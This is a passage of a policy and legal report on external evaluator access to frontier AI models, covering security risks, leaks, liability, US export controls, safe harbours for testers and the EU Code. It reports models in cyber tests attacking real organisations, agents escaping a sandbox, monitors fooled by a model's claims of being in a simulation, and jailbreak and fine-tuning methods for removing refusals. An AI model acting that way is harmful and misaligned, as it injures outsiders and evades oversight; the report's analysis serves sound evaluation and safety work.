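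| Copying through outputs | Text for training a rival model, or clues to the design | Many queries, especially with raw reasoning or log-probabilities | No, but the copy is partial |

Theft of the weights is the worst of these risks, but if the model stays on the developer's servers, a thief who breaks into an evaluator's systems won't find the weights there.

A stolen login is more likely, and the high rate limits that agent tests need make it more serious. At 2 million tokens a minute, a thief who went unnoticed for a weekend could use about 5.8 billion tokens, enough for 115 hacking attempts of 50 million tokens each.

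Leaked findings vary a lot in how much they would help an attacker. A test score is nearly useless, but anyone can use a jailbreak that works on the public product until the developer fixes it. Bowen and colleagues used only 55 examples to remove refusals from Llama. A similar set would fit in an email, and an attacker could try it on any model that allows fine-tuning. Transcripts may be the most dangerous leak, because any good instructions for making a weapon that a helpful-only model has written remain dangerous after the developer has closed every account.

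Copying is probably the security risk that evaluators increase least, since ordinary customers can already collect a model's answers in bulk. Raw reasoning is an exception because customers often can't see it, and log-probabilities can reveal a model's width and last layer. Long agent tests also produce a lot of text. Perhaps only a fiftieth of the tokens are new, because agents keep rereading their history, but a test that used 48.6 billion tokens would still produce about a billion new ones, including some tool output.

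### RUSI's matrix of access and risk

Hurel and colleagues mapped these dangers in May 2026 for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with support from Google. They consulted 39 experts from AI companies, evaluators, security firms and government, mostly through three online workshops. Their matrix covers private evaluators of closed models, not government regulators, and rates how much each kind of access would help with eight kinds of risk:

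- High means that the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder without it.
- Medium means that the access helps meaningfully but isn't the main route.
- Low means that it contributes little or only indirectly.

The table regroups their ratings and leaves out the combinations they considered not applicable. "Rebuilding" means learning enough about how the developer made a model to make a similar one, and "lingering access" means access that continues after the agreed period.

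| Access | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs, including log-probabilities | Safety bypass | Theft, weaponisation, stolen credentials, lingering access | Rebuilding, accidental exposure |
| Reading the model's internals | Theft, accidental exposure | Rebuilding, safety bypass, weaponisation, stolen credentials | |
| Writing to the model's internals | Manipulation, safety bypass, weaponisation, lingering access | Theft, accidental exposure, stolen credentials | |
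| Configuration, such as system prompts | | Safety bypass, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, lingering access | Manipulation |
| Training data | Rebuilding, accidental exposure | Manipulation, weaponisation, stolen credentials | Safety bypass |
| Test data and results | Accidental exposure | Rebuilding, safety bypass, stolen credentials | Manipulation, weaponisation |
| Tools and scaffold | Lingering access | Safety bypass | |
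| Computing infrastructure | Stolen credentials, lingering access | Theft, manipulation, weaponisation, accidental exposure | Rebuilding, safety bypass |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that write access carries the highest risk because it lets an attacker tamper with the model directly, for example by planting a backdoor (a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour) or removing safety controls. They rate the overall risk lowest for queries and for test data and results. They recommend guarding against stolen credentials and lingering access in every evaluation, because both can make all the other risks worse.

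The ratings are useful for deciding what to protect, but they don't measure how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do. Some of the high ratings are also nearly true by definition. Manipulating a model requires some way to change it, so write access was bound to score high for manipulation. Queries score high for safety bypass, but every customer can already send queries and try to jailbreak the product. To estimate the risk that one more evaluator adds, a developer has to subtract the risk that already exists, which the matrix doesn't do.

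### Two views of fine-tuning

Charnock and colleagues were much less worried about security in January 2026. They describe their middle level of access, which includes unfiltered fine-tuning, control over sampling, and log-probabilities, as "unlikely to pose significant security risks". They think developers can probably manage any remaining risks through API access, secure hardware, non-disclosure agreements and practices from other industries, such as dividing sensitive duties between several people.

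The two teams hardly disagree about log-probabilities, which Hurel and colleagues include in one of their lowest-risk categories. They differ on fine-tuning, mostly because Hurel and colleagues rate the access itself and list the controls separately, while Charnock and colleagues judge the risk with sensible controls in place.

Hurel and colleagues also put fine-tuning in the same row as direct changes to the weights and to the safety controls. Charnock and colleagues separate fine-tuning from those changes. They put custom training objectives and full access to activations and gradients in their highest level, where they too see the most significant security risks.

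Fine-tuning needn't change the model that customers use. Hurel and colleagues describe manipulation as a lasting change that affects all later users. An evaluator who fine-tunes a private copy on the developer's servers can't cause such a change unless the developer puts the altered copy into the product, so Charnock and colleagues' judgment seems more accurate for this arrangement. The RUSI rating is right for an evaluator who can write to the weights that customers use, but few capability tests require that access.

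Charnock and colleagues are less convincing about the material an evaluator keeps after the test. They say elsewhere in their paper that fine-tuning datasets and methods for bypassing safeguards could help attackers if somebody leaked them or stored them insecurely. Keeping the model on the developer's servers doesn't remove that risk, because the evaluator may have created the dataset on its own computers.

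Neither team deals well with models without safeguards. The RUSI matrix sorts access by type and has no row for them. Charnock and colleagues put helpful-only models in their lowest level of access, which they say keeps strong security guarantees. But for misuse, the choice of version matters more than the depth of access, because somebody who wants help with a weapon would much rather steal a login to a helpful-only model than a set of log-probabilities.

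Once an evaluator has a helpful-only model, the right to fine-tune it adds danger only if the training makes the model more capable. In OpenAI's cyber tests of gpt-oss, fine-tuning added almost no capability. When fine-tuning does make a model much more capable, the developer has a stronger reason to find that out.

### What has gone wrong so far

The best-known leak through outsiders involved Meta's LLaMA. In February 2023 Meta distributed the model to approved external researchers, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues attribute the leak to human and technical errors and inadequate protection. The leak is a good argument against sending weights to outsiders, but a weak one against letting them query or fine-tune a model that stays with the developer.

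As of December 2026, there appears to be no public case of anyone breaking into an outside evaluator and stealing a closed frontier model or gaining use of one without safeguards. However, in March 2026, attackers who had broken into the evaluator METR stole a key that gave them access to public models. A key to an unreleased model could presumably have been stolen in the same way.

The lack of known thefts is weak evidence of safety. Even if nobody stole any of the 30 models that AISI assessed between 2023 and 2025, the true rate of theft could be nearly 10% per model at the 95% confidence level. Hurel and colleagues also point out that companies disclose few incidents.

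A leak through a contractor shows how restricted access can fail. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, relays Bloomberg's report that a private chat group got into Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used that member's access and information from an earlier leak to guess where the model was. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, Anthropic found no evidence that the incident affected its core systems. The group reportedly didn't use the model for cyberattacks, but it still had access when the story came out about two weeks later.

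The security executive David Lindner told Fortune that such a leak was bound to happen because Anthropic had given access to about 40 companies, and so probably to thousands of people. A typical evaluation involves far fewer people, though they may have a version of the model with fewer safeguards.

The most serious known incidents at an evaluator involved none of the four harms in the table. The models themselves attacked outsiders. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests that used environments from Irregular, an outside evaluator. Anthropic's prompts told the models that they had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, they did have it, and in three incidents they broke into the systems of real organisations:

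- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared a name with its fictional target. It extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. It then used credentials stolen from a security company to get further into that company's systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application. It stopped after it realised that the target was real.

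The models ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring. Unlike helpful-only models, they had safety training, but it didn't prevent the attacks. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in an environment built by the same evaluator. Anthropic also mentions a separate incident that AISI reported from its own testing of Mythos 5.

Anthropic first described the three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. After a longer study, it decided that it had been too ready to accept the models' stated belief that they were in a simulation, and concluded that their reasoning had been biased and their actions reckless. A closed network would have prevented the attacks, but an evaluator can't assume that a model will behave well if the network turns out to be open.

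A failure at one evaluator can affect several developers. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, reports that incidents at all three companies involved the testing vendor Irregular. There are few specialist evaluators, so it is hard for developers to avoid sharing them. It makes sense for developers to tell one another quickly when an evaluator's set-up fails.

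### Protections and their costs

**Developer-hosted interfaces** do the most to prevent theft of the weights, because only the outputs leave the developer's servers. But they cost money to build, and some designs slow the evaluation down. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* discusses a design that accepts many kinds of tests but requires the model's owner to read and approve all the code first.

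In **sandboxed fine-tuning**, the developer trains a private copy of the model for the evaluator, as it would for a fine-tuning customer, and deletes it when the evaluation ends. This protects the public model from tampering, but it doesn't protect against a stolen login. The developer also has to keep a large extra model running for one user. Training a small add-on instead, as LoRA does, would reduce the storage needed.

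**On-site work** gives the developer the most control. If the model without safeguards can be used only from machines inside the developer's building, an outsider can't get in with a stolen password. Tlaie and Farrell preferred this arrangement in 2025 but thought it unfeasible then, because governments might see foreign inspectors as a threat to their sovereignty. That problem applies mainly to compulsory international inspections, and companies have since agreed to host evaluators voluntarily. Travel and escorts still take time, and an evaluator with secret tests has to bring them into the developer's building.

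**Secure hardware** could stop the evaluator from copying the model and the developer from reading the tests. It runs code in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that the machine's operator can't see into. Tlaie and Farrell considered this the most promising technical way to protect private inputs, but said in 2025 that nobody knew whether it could handle models with billions of weights. An early demonstration covered only benchmarks and revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. Homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, was much further from practical use with large language models.

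**Expiring credentials** are the cheapest protection. Two break-ins in October 2026 show why they matter, although neither involved an evaluator of frontier models:

- Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the makers of LiteLLM, a tool for AI developers, accidentally published a key in May. They removed the file but didn't cancel the key, and an attacker used it months later to spread software that stole passwords. Within about four and a half hours of releasing it, the attacker was checking which Amazon AI models the stolen accounts could use.
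- Brinsa (2026), in *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing*, describes an intruder who used a key from an inactive account at Comet, a company that makes software for testing AI applications, and obtained 29 more keys.

Automatic expiry would probably have stopped both intruders, since both used old access keys. It does little against a thief who uses a new key within hours of stealing it, so Hurel and colleagues also recommend multifactor authentication, hardware security keys and monitoring for unusual activity. An unattended agent can't press a button on a security key before every query, but the evaluator can require a button press to start a run and tie the run's temporary access key to particular machines. That temporary key has to last as long as the run, which may be several days.

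**Vetting** mainly protects against insiders. Hurel and colleagues recommend screening staff and assessing an evaluator's security before granting access. This takes time and favours large, established organisations. Developers that do their own vetting can also use security as an excuse to keep out critics. Tlaie and Farrell suggest that national bodies, such as AI safety institutes, could accredit evaluators instead. Evaluators would then also avoid a separate check for each developer.

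Contracts can add penalties for carelessness and deadlines for reporting dangerous discoveries, but they work mostly after the damage is done.

**Live monitoring** is the main protection against a repeat of the incidents with Irregular's environments. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour in those incidents. Monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because they also classified the model's claims about being in a simulation as true. This is another reason to base alarms on network connections and actions, and use the model's reasoning only as extra evidence. Partners must now meet Anthropic's requirements before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

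### Logging and secret tests

Full logs help a developer catch a thief, a dishonest evaluator or a runaway agent. They also show the developer what the evaluator is testing. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* defines the conflict with sets. Let *P* be what a party wants to keep private and *R* what it needs from the other side, with *M* for the model's owner and *E* for the evaluator. There is a mutual privacy problem when

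*P*_M ∩ *R*_E ≠ ∅ and *P*_E ∩ *R*_M ≠ ∅

The evaluator may need an unprotected model, but the developer wants to restrict access to it. The developer also needs assurance that the evaluator is keeping to the agreed limits. The obvious way to get it is to watch the tests, which the evaluator wants to keep private.

Evaluators have good reasons to keep their tests private. If the questions end up in training data, a later model may remember the answers. Questions about cyberattacks or weapons can be sensitive. Casper and colleagues warn that developers could also tune a model to the test. The mutual-privacy paper compares this with Volkswagen's cars, whose software recognised official emissions tests from signs such as the steering wheel's position and changed how the emission controls worked. An AI developer wouldn't need to detect a test, because it usually knows when one is taking place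 and controls the model throughout.

Some developers offer "zero data retention", a promise not to store queries, but it wasn't clear in 2025 whether an evaluator could verify it. When the makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning test evaluated OpenAI's o3, they used a "semi-private" set of questions and kept their fully private set away from OpenAI's servers. Few evaluators of dangerous capabilities can afford to write a second set of expert questions so that they can keep one private.

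The paper considers the opposite view, that developers should see the tests so that they can help improve them. After an early evaluation by METR (then called ARC), Anthropic said it could have helped the team find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about the team's methods. The paper argues that developers can provide much of this help by telling evaluators more about the model. Evaluators might have to rediscover some things the developer already knows, but the extra independence may be worth it.

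The 2026 incidents strengthen the case for keeping logs. Anthropic found the first three by searching the transcripts of 141,006 test runs. It could initially reach only two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the attacks. Without transcripts, the attacks might never have been discovered. The first search also missed the fourth incident, so somebody needs to keep the transcripts long enough to search them again.

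Someone other than the developer could keep the transcripts. The paper suggests a neutral intermediary who can see the whole evaluation and tell each side only what it needs to know. The developer could see the volume and timing of queries, while the intermediary stored the full transcripts and opened them if something went wrong. METR is doing part of this job as it investigates the Anthropic incidents, with wide access to transcripts and staff. An intermediary can't guarantee that the developer has no copy of its own, because the questions have to reach the developer's model in readable form. Only secure hardware could prevent the developer from keeping a copy, and that hardware may not be ready.

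For now, the right compromise between secrecy and logging depends on the test. A question-and-answer test in biology gives the model no tools, so it can't attack anybody. The questions are expensive to write and easy to reuse, so keeping them secret matters more than keeping detailed logs. But a hacking test with an unprotected agent could harm outsiders within minutes, so somebody independent of the evaluator should be able to read the transcripts, even if the developer learns something about the tasks.

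### The developer's own staff

A developer's own staff also use models without safeguards, and some work closely with the weights. The risk an evaluator adds should therefore be compared with the risk the developer already accepts.

Insiders at the companies are a real threat. In 2025, US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the systems Google uses to train AI models. In-house tests can also go wrong. In the Hugging Face incident, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped through an unknown flaw in a software storage system and also attacked OpenAI's research infrastructure. If an evaluator reaches the model only through an API, an agent that escapes from the evaluator's network is at least further from the developer's weights.

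A rough calculation shows what the comparison depends on. Suppose 300 of a developer's staff can use a helpful-only model, and an evaluator adds 10 people:

- If everybody is equally likely to leak something or lose a login, the evaluator raises the risk by 3%.
- If the evaluator's people are ten times as likely to do so, because their organisation has weaker security, it raises the risk by 33%.
- Five such evaluators would raise it by 167%.
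- If their access worked for only four weeks a year, the increase would fall to about 13%.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how both sides could be right. One well-protected evaluator with temporary access adds little to the risk of misuse, while several poorly protected ones with permanent access could more than double it. The evaluator's security and the length of access matter more than whether the people with access are outsiders. Developers don't usually publish how many of their own staff can use helpful-only models. A developer that refuses access on security grounds should be willing to disclose that number, at least to a regulator.

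## Liability, export controls and legal protection for testers

Suppose a thief steals an evaluator's login, gets a helpful-only model to write malware, and uses the malware to shut down a hospital's computers. The hospital is unlikely to recover much money from the thief, but it could sue the evaluator for careless security or the developer for handing over the model. The general rules of negligence are well settled, but no court appears to have decided a case like this, so lawyers can only guess how a court would apply those rules to an AI model.

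### Who pays for the harm

In US and English law, the hospital would have to prove that the defendant owed it a duty of care, was careless, and caused its loss. The hospital's main difficulty is that a criminal did the damage. Courts don't usually hold one person responsible for another's deliberate crime, but they make exceptions for people who controlled the source of the danger. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders escaped from an island camp after their guards had gone to bed, and damaged a yacht. England's highest court held that the Home Office could owe the yacht's owner a duty of care. A developer or evaluator in charge of a model without safeguards is in a roughly similar position to the Home Office's.

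US courts sometimes decide whether a defendant was negligent using a formula from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in a 1947 case. Under the formula, a defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Suppose hardware security keys for ten staff cost $1,000 and cut the chance of a $100 million loss by one in 10,000. The keys reduce the expected loss by $10,000, so an evaluator who didn't buy them looks negligent. The developer would face a similar test over how well it vetted the evaluator.

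In England and some US states, if the developer and the evaluator were both careless, the hospital could recover its whole loss from either and leave them to divide the bill. It would probably choose the developer, which has more money. Hurel and colleagues assign each of their recommended controls to the developer, the evaluator or both, which could help a court decide who failed. Blame would be harder to divide for incidents like those in Irregular's test environments, where each company misunderstood what the other had set up.

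An evaluator that wrongly reports that a model is harmless could be sued for negligence. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that a company's auditors owed no duty of care to investors who had relied on the published accounts to buy shares. An evaluator could probably use a similar defence against people who lost money by relying on its report, but it would be weaker against people who were injured.

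### Contracts and insurance

A contract between the developer and the evaluator can set how they split a loss, but it can't stop a third party, such as a hospital harmed by a leak, from suing. Developers may ask for an indemnity, which is a promise to cover their losses. Suppose an evaluator with $3 million in the bank and $10 million of insurance promises to cover any loss from a leak. If a leak causes $200 million of damage, the evaluator can pay at most $13 million, or 6.5% of the loss, and doing so would bankrupt it.

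The insurer might not pay either, because policies often leave out some of the harms that dangerous capability tests are about. Commercial policies commonly exclude harm from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and since 2023 Lloyd's of London has required its insurers to exclude some state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies.

A cap on damages is more realistic than an unlimited indemnity. The evaluator could be liable up to the amount of insurance it can buy, and the developer for the rest, unless the evaluator acted deliberately or recklessly. This seems fair, since the developer built the model and will profit from it.

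Confidentiality terms need similar limits. A developer has good reason to keep its trade secrets and working jailbreaks private. But if the evaluator needs the developer's consent to publish anything at all, the developer can suppress a bad result. The contract should let the evaluator publish its conclusions and warn the authorities about a serious danger.

### When a finding becomes evidence

A test can hurt the developer even if nothing leaks. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards that let them use it to find software flaws and potentially exploit them. AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, their findings prompted the government's concerns. On 12 June the Commerce Department blocked foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a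 restriction that lasted 18 days. Anthropic said it couldn't separate out foreign users at short notice, so it took both models down for everyone, days after unveiling them. The department also threatened the company with criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026).

People who sue a developer could also demand an evaluator's report. If the report warned that the model could help with an attack, it would be good evidence that the developer should have foreseen one. Sending the report through lawyers may not keep it secret. In 2020, a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an outside security firm's report on a data breach, because the bank would have commissioned much the same report without a lawsuit.

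Refusing outside tests doesn't reliably protect a developer from liability, because a developer that avoided learning about a danger its competitors test for could look careless. Acting on test findings and keeping a record of the response is better protection.

Developers have a fair complaint about what governments may do with a finding. Rozenshtein, a law professor, notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessment finds unacceptably risky. Amodei also wanted protection against arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein calls the June order a "standardless export letter". *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, reproduces a letter in which four members of Congress asked the department for the technical evaluations behind the order and the names of any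 outside evaluators who took part.

### What counts as an export

US export law can apply even if nothing physical leaves the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a part of the Commerce Department, runs the Export Administration Regulations. A developer who wants to share something with an evaluator has to ask four questions:

1. Do the regulations cover it? They cover goods, software and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use something. They mostly leave out information that is already public.
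2. Is sharing it an export? Sending it abroad is. So is releasing technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, which counts as a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently gained citizenship or permanent residency. US permanent residents don't count as foreign.
3. Does this export need a licence? That depends on the control list, the destination, the recipient and the purpose. BIS can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that it needs a licence for a particular export.
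4. If so, does an exception apply?

The law on these steps is settled for items such as a machine tool blueprint. For AI models, lawyers disagree mostly about the second step. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that letting someone query a model is probably not a release, because the user sees only the model's answers, not its weights, architecture or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology does not count as a release.

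The government's best reply is that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation. The essay compares this with recovering source code from object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Engineers can sometimes do that, with difficulty, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. The essay concludes that handing over the weights, by contrast, probably is a release of technology, since the weights and architecture together are the whole working model.

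### The rise and fall of the control on weights

In January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which put closed model weights on the control list under the code 4E091. According to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, the control covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Exporting their weights to any country required a licence unless an exception applied. BIS would normally approve licences for listed allies, including the UK, and refuse them for everyone else. The rule exempted open-weight models and, according to the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, closed models less powerful than the best open ones.

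In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, but the rule stayed in the regulations. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, decided that the blanket non-enforcement policy was a rule that the Commerce Department should have sent to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury advised that the Diffusion Rule was therefore still legally in effect, and warned clients that the government has five years to bring a case.

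On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the rule that controlled exports of AI model weights, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that this removed 4E091, the control list's only entry for model weights. A developer who sent covered weights abroad without a licence in October 2026 could in theory face a case until October 2031, but this seems very unlikely because BIS says it never enforced the rule.

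### Control by letter

BIS can still restrict a model by writing to its developer, as it did in June. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), that letter was new in treating a model itself as a controlled item and remote access through an API as an export. BIS had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which companies have widely relied on, that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS didn't already have that power.

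The letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but the letter applied to all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's own staff. It would have excluded an evaluator in London.

Some lawyers are more sympathetic to the government. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* presents the case for the order, which is that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that the cautious course is to stop access first and argue about the technical facts later. Stopping access first is a reasonable way to handle an emergency, but it doesn't settle whether access is an export.

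No court has answered the question either. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued over the order but dropped the case when access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. In the letter lifting the controls, quoted in techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, the department reserved the right to reimpose them if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments.

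### A London evaluator with staff of several nationalities

Suppose that in December 2026 a US developer gives an evaluator in London access to a hosted helpful-only model, and later sends the evaluator the weights. The evaluator's staff are British, French, Indian and Chinese, and BIS has sent no letter about the model.

| What happens | Position under US export rules | How firm this is |
|---|---|---|
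| Staff query the hosted model from London | Probably not an export of the model | Long-standing BIS opinions and most of the lawyers quoted here; the June order took the opposite view, and no court has ruled |
| The model's answer contains controlled weapons information | Possibly an export of that information | Untested for AI outputs |
| The developer sends the weights to London | An export, but probably one that needs no licence | Lawyers' opinion that weights are technology; the list entry for them is gone |
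| A Chinese employee in London opens the weights | A "deemed reexport" to China, probably with no licence needed at present | Settled rule for technology; lawyers' opinion for weights |
| BIS sends the developer a letter like June's | All of this may need a licence | BIS has done it once; its legality is untested |

In the fourth row, an employee born in China who is now a British citizen or permanent resident would count as British. The evaluator can't simply keep its Chinese staff off the project to be safe, because Britain's Equality Act 2010 treats nationality as part of race. It should take legal advice before assigning work by nationality.

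If BIS restricted the model, the developer would have to consider indirect and automated use as well as use by employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns that deemed exports can involve contractors and affiliates who use a controlled model indirectly, and company systems that send it requests automatically. An evaluator's scaffold also sends requests to the model automatically.

A letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations named in an annex and their foreign employees. A developer could ask for its evaluators to be put on such a list before testing starts, and approval would solve most of these problems.

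### When the answer itself is controlled

When a model is hosted in the United States, its weights stay there, but its answers go to London. Rozenshtein has suggested that an answer could be controlled technology if it contains information necessary to develop a controlled item. According to Just Security, today's leading models can probably produce information covered by the Export Administration Regulations or the stricter arms rules (ITAR). Just Security also points out that these rules suit single transfers between known parties and are poorly suited to a system that writes new answers on demand.

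Export controls mostly exempt public information, and much of what a model writes about weapons is already in textbooks. But a good capability test is meant to elicit information that textbooks don't contain, so the most informative answers are the ones most likely to be controlled. It is also unclear who the exporter would be if a tester in London typed the prompt and a server in Virginia sent the reply.

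For most cyber and biology tests, the developer and the outside evaluator can probably manage export-control risk by agreeing in advance which topics are off limits and who may read the transcripts. For the few tests that seek export-controlled details, the developer should get a licence first or have US staff run the tests in the United States.

### Testers' own legal risks

An invited evaluator has permission to attack the developer's model, and the contract should state how far that permission goes. An uninvited researcher with an ordinary account has less legal protection. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes access to a computer without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court decided that people entitled to see information don't exceed their authorised access just by using it for an improper purpose. Courts have not yet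 settled whether a jailbreak counts as unauthorised access.

Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but that policy doesn't stop companies from suing researchers. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 was passed without a specific defence for such research, and in December 2025 a minister said the government was working on one.

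A developer can't authorize attacks on other people's systems. If an agent escapes and attacks one, the evaluator's staff probably haven't committed a hacking offence as long as they honestly believed the network was closed, because these offences generally require knowledge or intent. The victims could still sue for negligence, and after the incidents of 2026, an evaluator who never checked the network would have a poor defence.

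A more common problem is that terms of service often forbid users to bypass safeguards, and a company can close the account of anyone who does. Breaking these terms is normally a breach of contract, not a crime.

Laws on weapons information vary widely by country. In the United States, it is a crime to distribute instructions for explosives or weapons of mass destruction if you intend them to be used for a violent federal crime or know that the recipient intends to use them for one. An honest evaluator would meet neither condition. In Britain, section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect information likely to be useful to a terrorist, even without a terrorist purpose. Having a "reasonable excuse" is a defence, and the law gives academic research as an example. A private evaluator would probably have such an excuse too, but would be wise to record the purpose of the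 test, limit who can read the answers, and delete what it doesn't need.

### Safe harbours

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI companies promise good-faith researchers two safe harbours. Under the legal one, a company agrees not to sue people who follow its rules for reporting flaws. The technical one protects researchers from losing their accounts, for instance by letting independent reviewers vet them or hear their appeals. Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, had lost access to the image generator Midjourney after showing that it could reproduce frames from films.

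A 2025 follow-up, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, added standard forms for reporting flaws and a shared system for sending reports to every affected developer. The EU Code also asks signatories not to retaliate against good-faith evaluators.

One objection is that criminals would pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues would protect only people who follow the disclosure rules, which excludes a thief who uses a jailbreak to attack a hospital. It is harder to settle who decides what counts as good faith. If the company decides, its promise not to sue will protect testers least when their findings embarrass it, which is why the proposal for independent reviewers matters. The promise also doesn't bind prosecutors or other companies.

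Researchers have also sought government protection, with little success. In 2024 the US Copyright Office turned down a request to exempt AI safety research from the ban on bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that the researchers' main obstacles were account bans and terms of service, which an exemption would not remove.

A safe harbour lets evaluators test the public product without fear of being sued by its developer. Evaluators who want models without safeguards need more, because a safe harbour doesn't give them a helpful-only model or protect them from a hospital's negligence claim.

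"Safe harbour" can also mean legal protection for developers whose models pass an outside assessment. This could encourage developers to admit evaluators, but it also gives them a reason to choose lenient ones. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. Developers should receive this protection only if the evaluator had the access it needed, including to a version of the model without safeguards.

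### Government testers

Government evaluators avoid several of these problems. They can have staff with security clearances and rooms approved for secret work, which matters most for nuclear weapons. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment somebody creates it, even outside the government. Whether that applies to text from a private company's AI model is untested, and a private evaluator has little reason to risk a legal test case. The government's best-known attempt to enforce the rule against a publisher ended in 1979, when it dropped its case against a magazine. Instead of using a private evaluator, Anthropic has let the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear arsenal, test its models in a classified setting.

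Export rules also include an exception for many exports to allied governments' agencies for official use, so AISI could receive some things that a private evaluator in the same country could not. A letter like the one from June could override that exception.

The British government is liable for its employees' negligence in much the same way as a private employer. The US government also accepts some liability, but it is immune from claims over many policy decisions, so a victim might recover nothing even after a serious failure.

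Security clearance doesn't give a government tester the right to demand a model. CAISI relies on voluntary agreements, and AP describes the June 2026 executive order on vetting models before release as voluntary too. Outsiders can't easily see the rules for that vetting, and the advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing to obtain the framework that the White House could use (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

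Apart from concerns about CAISI's security, developers have reason to be wary of it because it belongs to the Commerce Department, as does BIS. A developer who gives CAISI a model without safeguards is therefore giving evidence to the department that took Fable 5 off the market. A written agreement on how CAISI may share its findings with BIS, and on the developer's right to respond before BIS acts, would remove much of that worry while still letting the government learn of real dangers.

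## What codes, standards and laws require

CAISI can only ask an American developer for its model, while the European Commission can demand one under the EU's AI Act and has been able to enforce this since August 2026. Most leading developers have also promised to give outside evaluators access to their models by signing the EU Code.

The relevant part of the Code is the *Safety & Security Chapter*, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, and a company that follows it can use it to show that it complies with the Act's rules for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The experts who led the drafting expected the rules to cover only 5 to 15 companies.

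How much the Code requires depends on a few words, not all of which its glossary defines. A list introduced by "including" is a minimum. "Appropriate" means suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, so the developer makes the first judgment about what is appropriate but must base it on that test rather than on preference. The Code does not define "adequate", the word it usually uses to describe access.

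### Before release

Before a signatory to the Code puts a new model on the EU market, it must test the model for four kinds of risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. Unless an exemption applies, qualified independent evaluators must test it too. The table separates what the Code requires at this stage from what it leaves to judgment.

| Subject | Firm duty | Left to judgment |
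|---|---|---|
| Version without safeguards | Adequate access to the model | Whether the version with the fewest safeguards is always part of this |
| Internals and raw outputs | Adequate access to the model | Activations, gradients, logits and reasoning text, "as appropriate" |
| Elicitation | At least state of the art, and as good as the relevant attackers could manage | Which techniques to use |
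| Time | Enough to adapt, run and analyse the tests competently | How long that is; 20 business days is an example |
| Computing budget | Enough for long runs, parallel runs and repeats | The amount |
| Engineering support | Includes help to find bugs and refusals that lower scores | The amount |
| Secrecy of tests | No storing or analysing of the evaluators' inputs and outputs without their permission | |

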